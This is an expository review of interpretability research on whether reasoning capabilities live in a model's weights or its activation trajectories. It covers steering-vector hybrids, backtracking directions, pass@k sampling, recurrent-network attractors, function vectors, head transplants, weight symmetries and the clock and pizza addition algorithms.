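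They counted C strictly. Their update to Qwen3.5-4B has 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Including the list of values, it takes 7,726 bits for mathematics and 3,426 for programming. With 456,285 mathematics questions, the penalty is

√(7,726 × 0.693 / 912,570) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percentage points. The full bound, with 95% confidence, still exceeded the base model's accuracy in all four domains they tried, which also included general knowledge and database queries.

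The guarantee requires that the new questions come from the same source as the training questions and that the base model be independent of the training sample. The second condition fails if pretraining included the training questions. The guarantee therefore limits what the small update could have memorised, but it doesn't show whether the base model had already memorised the material.

### A hybrid of the base and trained models

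Venhoff and colleagues tried to reconstruct the difference between a base model and a reasoning model from individual parts. They propose that the base model already has reasoning mechanisms, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that reasoning training teaches it when to use each one.

They first had the trained model write solutions, averaged its activations over each sentence, and sorted the averages with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a limited set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction became a category of reasoning, and the autoencoders they used had 5 to 15 categories per model.

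Next, they ran the trained model's solutions through the base model and marked every place where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the trained model's token at those places. A small additional network set the steering strength.

The hybrid then writes a solution one token at a time:

1. Both models process the text so far.
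2. If they prefer the same next token, the hybrid writes it.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the trained model's current state.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream, and the base model chooses the token.

If the hybrid does as well as the trained model, it has recovered 100% of the gap. For three trained models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, the results on MATH-500 were:

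| Trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Over three mathematics tests, the hybrid recovered an average of about 76% of the gap in the four pairs trained with reinforcement learning, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For distillation, meaning supervised fine-tuning on solutions that another reasoning model wrote, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, but this matches their individual results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled pairs average 8.5%.

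They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds or changes mechanisms. This fits the TinyLoRA results, where imitating solutions from elsewhere also required a larger change than reinforcement learning did. But they acknowledge that the low figure for distillation may only reflect difficulty in finding suitable vectors.

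The main weakness is that the hybrid needs the trained model at every token to determine whether to steer and which category to use. Both choices can carry information about the solution. If the hybrid steers 18 tokens (6%) of a 300-token solution and there are 15 categories, the positions can carry up to 300 × 0.327 ≈ 98 bits and the categories up to 18 × log₂ 15 ≈ 70 bits. The total is up to 168 bits per question, while a whole-number answer below 1,000 takes only 10.

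Venhoff and colleagues argue that such sparse steering carries too little information to produce correct answers by manipulating tokens. The calculation shows that it could carry enough, but not that the hybrid uses it that way. The steering more plausibly leaks information about where the base model makes errors. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit and the trained model would write the right one, their disagreement alone indicates that something is wrong at that point. The vectors were also trained on the trained model's tokens.

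The control experiments show that the hybrid needs the guidance. For the 1.5B and 32B models trained with reinforcement learning, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. Choosing categories at random cut this to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions gave −8% for the 1.5B model and 28% for the 32B model, and replacing the vectors with random directions made both worse than their base models. We would expect these results if training teaches timing, but also if the trained model passes on part of the solution.

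To separate the two explanations, one could train a classifier that takes only the base model's activations as input, and use it to set the times and categories. If the hybrid still worked, a small rule about timing would be enough without the trained model's own calculations.

The results also vary between models, which the average obscures. On MATH-500, the reinforcement-learning hybrids recovered 95% and 83% of the gap for the two smallest models but only 50% and 60% for the 7B and 32B models. These four pairs all use Qwen2.5, so the questions about its pretraining data apply here too.

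### A direction that only the trained model uses

A base model and a reasoning model trained from it can share a representation but use it differently. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The paper compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from it by distillation.

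They gave both models the same reasoning texts and collected activations 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the average activation elsewhere to get a direction for each model. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean they were parallel.

Adding the base model's direction to the trained model at layer 10 increased backtracking about as much as adding the trained model's own direction. Neither direction increased backtracking when added to the base model. The base model's direction doesn't work simply by making "Wait" more likely through the unembedding, so later layers in the trained model must turn it into backtracking.

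The transplant worked in only one direction. The base model had the representation, but fine-tuning seems to have connected it to backtracking. In terms of the earlier account of dispositions, the base model had only part of the causal basis of backtracking.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested a hybrid of the same two models, which recovered almost none of the gap (−3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5% on the three tests). Both results suggest that distillation changed how this model uses its activations, and that adding a direction to the base model doesn't reproduce the change.

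Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and in the steering tests they measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". Adding random noise also made the trained model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though adding their direction had a much larger effect. The direction was present throughout ordinary text and did not reliably predict backtracking, so it is probably only one of several triggers.

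### Rarely sampled or absent?

Another way to find out what a base model can do is to let it try many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical example, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. The trained model has a 90% chance of solving 60 of them and no chance of solving the other 40.

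| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a crossover of this kind in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when each had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions its base model could already reach, and tends to narrow the range of problems it can solve.

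With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. High scores at large k are therefore evidence of reasoning only if the steps leading to the correct answers are valid, or if guessing is very unlikely to succeed, as in programming.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how the base model's text is chosen, and needed neither training nor a program to check the answers. Their method approximates sampling from a sharpened distribution, in which the probability of each complete text is raised to a power and rescaled. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 4% and 96 wrong ones 1% each. Raising these to the fourth power gives the correct solution a share of

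0.04⁴ / (0.04⁴ + 96 × 0.01⁴) ≈ 73%.

Sharpening helps only if the model already gives the correct solution a higher probability than most individual wrong ones. Computing the probabilities of all possible texts is impossible, so Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite part of a solution and use the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. Their results nearly matched, and sometimes exceeded, those of reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and science. The sharpening exponent takes only a few bits to specify, but the rewriting adds a lot of computing, so the results are weaker evidence that the base model could already perform at that level.

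The results with single-layer vectors also hint that reasoning training partly sharpens the model's choices. Several of these vectors matched a full set of vectors across all layers when Qwen2.5-Math-7B always picked the most likely token, but none did when it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

Longer training may do more than sharpen abilities the base model already has. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its base model had failed in every attempt. Zhu, Alur and Kang likewise describe their tiny updates as giving the base model new capabilities, but they compare average accuracy per attempt, which can't distinguish a new capability from one the base model rarely used.

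Failure in every attempt doesn't show that a solution was absent either. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing. The same is true of Harding and Sharadin's program that picks every token at random, which has almost no abilities. The difference is in how small the chance is:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Bits of selection, −log₂ p |
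|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 10 |
| One in a million | 693,000 | 20 |
| A particular 20-token text, with random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 7 × 10⁹³ | 312 |

A test with 256 attempts per problem would usually detect the first of these but not the others. Neither 256 nor any other number of attempts is a special threshold.

Modest changes from training can also move a problem a long way along this scale. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds in 0.1% of attempts. Raising the chance per step to 95% brings this to 60%. The usual reinforcement learning methods can't start from a problem that the model never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward and training has no basis for favoring one over another. But practice on easier problems may improve steps that harder problems share, until the model sometimes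 solves the harder ones and training can use them too.

Harding and Sharadin propose that an action is available to a model to the extent that the model gives it probability, which fits this picture because it makes ability a matter of degree. It also matters whether the model selects the solution itself. Picking the one correct solution out of 1,024 attempts supplies up to 10 bits per question, or about 13,000 bits over the GSM8K test. The 13 numbers of Morris and colleagues supply 208 bits for the whole test, and the model then chooses its solutions without help.

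## Can a capability be read from the trajectory and moved with it?

Reasoning training can change the trajectory of a network's activations a great deal while changing its weights very little, which suggests that the capability might be the trajectory itself. The strongest version of the trajectory account is that a network has a capability if its state follows a certain kind of path whenever it is given the task. On this view, the weights matter only because they shape the paths, and any other weights that shaped them in the same way would give the network the same capability.

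The trajectory account is about all the paths the network would take, from any starting state and under any input. A single recorded path can't be the capability, because a capability also covers inputs the network has not yet received. The account comes from the study of recurrent networks, where it has been successful.

### How a recurrent network stores one bit

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step. If h is the current state and x the current input, the next state is

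h′ = F(h, x; θ)

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, explained trained recurrent networks through their fixed points, the states that F leaves unchanged. A fixed point is stable, or an attractor, if the state returns to it after a small push. It is unstable if the state moves away, and a saddle if the state returns from pushes in some directions but not in others.

One of their examples was the flip-flop task, in which brief positive or negative pulses arrive and the network must keep reporting the sign of the latest one. A network with a single unit can do this for one bit with the rule

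h′ = tanh(2h + x)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, this rule has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Close to 0, each step roughly doubles the distance from the fixed point, so 0 is unstable. Close to either of the others, each step cuts the distance to about a sixth, so both are stable. The network stores its bit as a choice between these two.

| Weight on h | Pulse | Successive states |
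|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0.96 → −0.80 → −0.92 → −0.95 → −0.96 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.96 → 0.72 → 0.90 → 0.95 → 0.96 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.96 → 0.45 → 0.22 → 0.11 → 0.05 |

A strong pulse carries the state across 0, and the state then settles at the other attractor without further input. A weak pulse doesn't carry it across 0, so the state returns to its original attractor and no trace of the pulse remains. With a weight of 0.5, the only fixed point is 0, so the network loses whatever it held.

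Larger networks require a numerical search. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the usual method, which looks for states that minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

or half the squared distance that the state would move in one step. The derivatives of F at each candidate then show in which directions it is stable. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) used this method on networks that judge whether a review is positive. It found a line of nearly fixed points, along which the state can hold a running score.

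The networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) stored three bits using eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits. After a pulse, saddles between these points directed the state to the correct one. These fixed points and saddles explain the networks' behavior much better than a list of their weights would. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* also reports that networks trained on the same task keep the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ, as the trajectory account predicts.

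Even here, a network can do the task well without one complete set of paths. An idealised three-bit memory has a 3 × 3 × 3 grid of fixed points, with 8 attractors at the corners and 19 saddles elsewhere. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) simplified trained networks by making some of their units linear and then retraining the networks. The simplified networks had about 41% of the ideal saddles, compared with 28% for the originals, but the originals generally made fewer errors.

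### From recurrent networks to transformers

In a recurrent network, the current state and the coming inputs determine everything that follows. The residual stream at one position of a transformer is not enough to do this, because later tokens can also attend to the states of earlier positions. Two texts could reach the same state at their last token and still continue differently. To determine what follows, a transformer's state would have to include the stored states for the whole text, so it would grow with each token. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, acknowledges this dependence on history but studies the final-layer states anyway, since each is a point in a space of fixed size.

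In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly argues that trajectories deserve their own level of explanation. One of Kelly's reasons is that attention is mathematically equivalent to the update of a modern Hopfield network, a memory whose state settles into stored patterns. Kelly notes that this equivalence holds only within a single forward pass, so it doesn't establish that generated text has attractors. Kelly proposes measuring how hard it is to push a model out of a mode of behaviour, divided by how hard it is to push it in. This ratio may reveal dynamics that other accounts miss, but a system can have attractors even when the ratio is 1. In the one-unit network, a pulse must exceed 1.92 in size to move the state from either attractor to the other, so the ratio is exactly 1.

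### Step regions in written reasoning

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to read reasoning as a path. They studied the base, instruction-tuned and distilled reasoning versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each model solved GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and the team recorded its state at the token just before each "Step" and just before the marker for the final answer. They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish the states before one step from those before all others.

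The states before Step 1 were over 99% separable at every layer in all three models. The states before Step 5 were harder to separate in the early layers. At the lowest layer, classifier accuracy was 58% for the base model and 77% for the distilled one, and accuracy exceeded 90% only after layer 6. At the best layer, classifiers trained on one model were usually more than 90% accurate on another.

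The base model therefore already has the step regions. Distillation mainly made the states before the final answer recognisable at earlier layers, with accuracy at the lowest layer rising from 93% in the base model to over 99%. The presence of these regions alone can't explain why the trained models solve problems better.

The regions might also reflect little more than a count. A model that must print "Step 4" next needs to represent that it has finished three steps. Sun and colleagues tested for effects of formatting by removing the instruction to number the steps. The instruction-tuned model still numbered them in 64.5% of its answers, but on the rest the classifiers still reached accuracies above 84% at the best layer, compared with 59% when trained on shuffled labels. These tests show that the regions don't depend on the word "Step", but a count of paragraphs or rough position in the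 answer could still explain them.

### Does the path predict more than the end state or the length?

Correct and incorrect solutions started out alike but differed near the end. In the instruction-tuned model, the average distance between the state before Step 1 and the state before Step 2 was 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. Between the last step and the answer marker, it was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones.

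Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer would be correct. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result from a single run was 0.87, and these are the best averages over three runs:

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
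| Number of steps | 0.649 |
| Output probabilities at the step boundaries | 0.765 |
| State before the answer marker | 0.859 |
| The same state and the movement since the last step | 0.853 |

Solution length explains only part of the result, since the AUC was still 0.847 when Sun and colleagues balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the last movement to the end state raised the AUC only from 0.81 to 0.83, averaged over layers in a single run. Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness depends on how the model reaches its end state as well as on the end state itself, but such a small gain gives little support for the part about how it gets there.

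The classifier uses the state just before the answer marker, when the model has finished its written reasoning and may already have stated the result, so it could be detecting a completed mistake instead of predicting one. It also generalizes poorly, with its AUC falling to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU, and 0.60 on GSM8K answers without the fixed format.

In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce the whole path to two numbers. One is the distance between the first and last states, divided by the number of tokens. The other is the average curvature, which is high when the state keeps changing direction. Correct solutions tended to have a larger distance per token and lower curvature.

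Their method did better than two classifiers based on hidden states, which they describe as restricted to the final token, in 21 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. In 10 of those 21, it led the better classifier by less than 0.01 AUC. The gains were more consistent on questions about social situations, ranging from 0.037 to 0.057 across all four models. The path may therefore add information on those questions, though the method also uses labelled solutions to choose the eight directions in which it measures movement.

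The measure depends on length because it divides by the number of tokens. If two solutions cover the same distance but one has twice as many tokens, the longer one scores half as high. Jiang and colleagues checked performance separately for solutions with up to four steps, five to eight, and more than eight, and the AUC for one model stayed between 0.748 and 0.775. Solutions within each group can still vary in length, and the main comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses length alone.

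The result for the distance before division is more convincing. When the number of tokens doubled, this distance grew by a factor of about 1.8 for correct solutions and 1.4 for incorrect ones, and 1.4 is also the factor for a random walk.

### What do changes of state reveal?

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, compared arguments with the same logical form but different topics and languages. The states clustered mainly by topic. The changes from one state to the next, which they call velocities, were more similar between arguments with the same logical form, even when their topics were unrelated. Shuffling the statements destroyed this similarity but preserved the similarity between states.

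Subtraction could produce much of this effect. Suppose each state is the sum of a topic vector, which stays the same throughout, and a vector for the current logical step:

yₜ = topic + stepₜ, so yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = stepₜ − stepₜ₋₁

The topic cancels, leaving only the logical part. The individual states already contained that information, but the larger topic vector obscured it. The experiment is good evidence that models represent logical structure separately from subject matter. It is weaker evidence that movement contains information that positions lack. Zhou and colleagues also built the arguments themselves, so the models' ability to represent their structure doesn't show that they can produce such arguments.

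Anderson asks whether the path is necessary, and compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For legal tasks, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the models' states fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It stayed at 501 for mathematics and barely changed for science. But Anderson measured the states at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning, so the drop isn't evidence about reasoning paths. Scale may also not be its only cause, because the smaller model came from Llama 3 and the larger from Llama 3.1.

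Anderson also trained a small network to predict the final state from the initial state and the first movement. On a legal classification task, a decoder trained on these predictions recovered the right answer token 63.6% of the time, ten points above the baselines. If this worked generally, the intermediate path would often be unnecessary. But the task only required sorting Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas, which may take little step-by-step reasoning.

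Another of Anderson's findings is a reason for caution about treating states at successive tokens as a path. The average cosine similarity between one movement and the next was about −0.4 in every domain and at both scales, which Anderson interprets as a universal oscillation. But if each state were an independent random draw around a common centre, the similarity would be close to −0.5 in many dimensions, because after moving right to reach a draw far to the right, the state would usually move back left. Most of the apparent oscillation would therefore occur even if successive states were unrelated.

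### Steering along the path

Sun and colleagues also changed the path, because prediction alone can't establish that it affects the answer. They averaged the states of correct solutions at each step to obtain an ideal path. When a new solution strayed too far from this path, they pushed its state back towards the average.

Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems. These percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with up to five steps. The direction of the state can evidently affect the outcome of longer solutions, but the numbers are small. The weights also still have to turn the corrected state into valid reasoning.

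Detecting an error is also easier than repairing it. In another experiment, a classifier flagged solutions likely to be wrong, and the software inserted an extra step before the answer. This corrected 26 of 90 flagged mistakes but made 14 correct solutions wrong, for a net gain of 0.9 points on GSM8K.

### Function vectors and task vectors

A stronger test of the trajectory account is to move a state into a run where the task would otherwise be missing. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model will usually answer "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Something in the model's activations must therefore represent the task that the examples imply.

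*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024) both found that an experimenter can extract such a state and use it elsewhere. In the example, the experimenter would average activations over many lists of opposites, then add the average to the model's activations as it processes "tall →" with no examples. If the model then answers "short", and also gives the right opposites for other words, the vector can't simply contain a single answer.

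*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A function vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% on prompts that left the required comparison unspecified. The same vector never succeeded on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The vector could supply a missing task but not replace one that the prompt already specified.

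### Can an attention head carry a computation to another prompt?

Quirke then tested individual attention heads and small sets of heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were simple arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. Researchers often assign a head a role if removing it hurts performance on the task, a classifier can read task information from its output, and restoring its original output in the same prompt repairs the damage. As a fourth check, Quirke moved the head's output into a prompt that required a different computation.

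Suppose the source prompt is 6 + 3 and the target prompt is 6 − 3. If the target run answers 9 after the transplant, the head's output may have carried addition or only the number 9. The same-answer control replaces the source prompt with one such as 3 × 3, which has the same answer but doesn't require addition. If this raises the probability of 9 just as much, the original transplant is no evidence that addition moved.

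A same-computation control uses a source that asks for the same computation as the target, here another subtraction. It can't switch the task from subtraction to addition, so any comparable effect it has must come from other content in the prompt. Quirke also compared some transplants with random changes of the same size and required the model's preferred answer to change, not just its probabilities.

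Qwen's handling of clock times looked promising. Removing five attention heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its previous value, while on every other task it stayed above about 62%. Restoring the most important head throughout the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it only during the answer repaired 6%.

Quirke then moved this head's output from a prompt about adding hours to one about subtracting them. The source prompt's answer became about 3.4 times as likely, but it became 3.8 times as likely in the control, where both prompts required the same computation. The transplant moved general content from the source prompt, including unrelated answers and answers in impossible formats. This is less surprising because the head is in the first layer, where its only input is the tokens themselves.

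Other heads had almost no effect, or the wrong one:

| Model and task | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of numbers | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons (another head) | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four checks. The trajectory account doesn't require a single head to carry the task. A combination of heads, an MLP or the whole residual stream might carry it instead, so these results are mainly evidence against assigning portable roles to individual heads. Quirke also ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task.

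The same negative results could also occur if the method never detects a portable computation, so Quirke trained three small transformers to add and subtract. All learned the tasks perfectly, but only one formed a compact state that determined which operation it performed. Adding the corresponding direction to that network raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with at most 33% for random directions. Such states can therefore exist, and the method can move at least one of them. But this result comes from the residual stream of a two-layer network and doesn't show that the method would find a state carried by attention in a large model.

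Quirke also tried the residual stream in Qwen, with problems such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A classifier could easily identify the inner operation from the activations, but adding the direction between the two operations produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts either way. This makes a true success rate above about 11% unlikely for that direction and layer. The result is weaker for one of the two switches, where the added vector hardly affected the output.

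### Answer, instruction or procedure

A successful transplant can move at least three different things, and they require different amounts from the network that receives them:

| What moves | Result on new questions | What the recipient must supply |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The same answer, whatever the question | A way to output it |
| An instruction | Correct answers to different questions | The procedure for the task |
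| A procedure | Correct answers, even if the recipient previously failed when told what to do | Only the means to run the procedure |

Function vectors look like instructions. They work on questions with different answers, but Qwen's layers still have to compute which number is larger. Similarly, the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues transplanted worked only in the model whose later layers could use it. The output of one of Qwen's arithmetic heads seems closer to an answer. Restoring the head throughout the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it during the answer repaired all the damage. A transplant can also move an intermediate result, as when Massoli and colleagues changed the current stop in a chain of links.

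Suppose we copy the state 0.96 from the one-unit memory into an identical network that holds −0.96. That network now holds the positive bit indefinitely. If we copy the same state into the network with a weight of 0.5, the value fades to 0.05 in four steps. The state carries the bit, but the ability to keep it depends on the recipient's weights. In the strong trajectory account, the capability is the whole arrangement of paths, so copying one state doesn't copy the capability.

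A vector of 4,096 numbers has more than enough room for the arithmetic tables in the Mano task, so size alone doesn't rule out moving a procedure. But the recipient would need layers that could read the tables from the vector and apply them in order. Testing for such a transfer would require a recipient that fails the task even with clear instructions and worked examples. The experimenter would then need to show that the transplant makes it succeed on many new questions. Function vectors don't meet this test when the recipient can already do the task from examples.

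## Do networks with different weights compute in the same way?

In the one-unit memory, changing a single weight from 2 to 0.5 destroyed the ability to keep a bit. Some other changes to a network's weights have no effect on its capabilities. If many settings of the weights give the same capability, a list of weights includes details irrelevant to it, and a coarser description may better capture what the networks have in common.

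### Reordering the hidden units

A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a number:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The first unit has an input weight of 1, the second has −1, and the network outputs the sum of their activations. Swapping the units changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the output the same for every x. But averaging the two lists of weights makes both input weights 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

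A layer of n hidden units has n! orderings, because any of the n units can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on. Three units have 6 orderings. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) trains networks with 1,024 units per layer, and 1,024! has 2,640 digits. Specifying one of these orderings takes about 8,769 bits, so much of the information in a file of weights may record only the order of the units. Units that compute max(0, ·) can also be rescaled, since max(0, 10x)/10 = max(0, x).

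These symmetries are a weak argument against locating capabilities in the weights. An account based on weights can treat all reordered and rescaled versions of a network as the same network, just as we can describe the structure that makes glass brittle without numbering its atoms. Networks that behave alike but can't be turned into one another by reordering and rescaling are a harder case for such an account.

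### Similar rhythms from different circuits

The pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, comes from a small group of neurons that fire in a fixed, repeating order. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated many versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* uses a model of this kind, with eight electrical currents in each cell and seven synapses between cells, which gives 3 × 8 + 7 = 31 strengths to set.

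*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* includes a collection of model circuits that all fire in the same order with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters span more than 94% of the allowed range.

That doesn't mean that any combination of values works. Consider two cells that excite each other with strengths a and b:

h₁′ = tanh(a h₂), h₂′ = tanh(b h₁)

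When activity is low, a signal that travels once around the loop comes back multiplied by ab. If ab is above 1, two cells that start with the same sign keep that sign, so the loop stores a bit. If ab is below 1, the activity fades.

| a | b | ab | Final activity of cells 1 and 2, from a positive start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.94 and 0.44 |
| 1.414 | 1.414 | 2 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.44 and 0.94 |
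| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 and 0 |

The circuit with strengths 4 and 0.5 and the circuit with strengths 0.5 and 4 are the same circuit with the cells swapped. The circuit with equal strengths also stores the bit, but it differs from them by more than a swap. Each strength can take any value from 0.5 to 4 in some working circuit, but a circuit with both strengths set to 0.5 fails.

In larger models too, many parameter settings can produce similar activity, while others produce different activity. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, varied eight parameters of a model of two leech neurons that inhibit each other. They sorted the 10,321,920 resulting versions into ten groups by electrical activity, an average of about a million per group. Some groups were spiking and others silent.

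Circuits that behave alike can also diverge when conditions change. Suppose we subtract 0.13 from the input to both cells of the loop at every step. The circuit with equal strengths settles at 0.69 in both cells and keeps its positive bit. The circuits with strengths of 4 and 0.5 switch to the negative state and lose the bit. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such hidden differences cryptic and notes that perturbations can reveal them. For example, injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons can reveal the strengths of individual connections.

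Whether the three working loops have the same capability therefore depends on whether the stated conditions include the constant subtraction.

### Comparing thousands of recurrent networks

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* compared 2,880 trained networks on each of three tasks. The tasks were to remember three bits, to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, and to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The networks covered every combination of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output), three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). For each task, the study trained each of these 96 configurations from 30 random starting points.

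In one comparison of the geometry of the networks' states, researchers gave two networks the same inputs, discarded the directions in which their states varied little, and searched for linear combinations of the remaining directions that matched as closely as possible. Reordering the units does not affect this measure, yet the networks still clustered by architecture and activation function. On the task with two noisy signals, some untrained networks resembled trained ones more than trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. The measure evidently depends on a network's architecture and activation function, sometimes more than on whether the network can do the task.

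The other comparison ignored distances and kept only the fixed points and the routes between them. For the three-bit task, the researchers started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The resulting graphs, one for each network, were very similar across architectures. Similarly, every working two-cell loop has two attractors, though their positions differ from loop to loop.

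Some of this agreement comes from the task and the method. Any network that must hold three bits indefinitely needs at least eight distinct resting states, so we would expect different architectures to have eight stable fixed points. The routes between those points are stronger evidence that the networks compute in the same way. The comparison also excluded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, though these were less than 10% of the total.

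The networks were less alike when the task was to add up a noisy signal. All the architectures approximated a line of fixed points, but the arrangement of those points was more similar among networks with the same activation function. The simplest architecture accumulated the signal along a single direction in state space, while those with gates (extra operations that control how much of the old state to keep) used many directions. Whether these count as one method or several depends on whether the number of directions matters.

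### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task may learn different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that small transformers can learn two different algorithms for addition with remainders. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. On a clock face with 12 positions, each number n is at an angle of 30n degrees. To add 10 and 3, the network starts from 300° and 90°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1).

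The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The result is the point at 30°, the position of 1, which is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions instead, which is (0.25, 0.067). This point lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the line and doubling its angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values:

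first coordinate: |0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183

second coordinate: (|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|)/√2 = 0.095

Each algorithm then scores every candidate by multiplying its coordinates by those of the result and adding the products:

| Candidate answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 0.866 | 0.174 |

Both algorithms output 1, but the pizza scores are lower and closer together because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is then always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, although the answers are 8 and 10. The clock algorithm gives every pair the same margin.

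Attention can multiply coordinates, while absolute values need only hidden units like the two at the start of this section. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was constant. Both learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, using several circles with different spacings. The network with constant attention behaved like the pizza algorithm. When the researchers kept only one circle at a time in its lookup table, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

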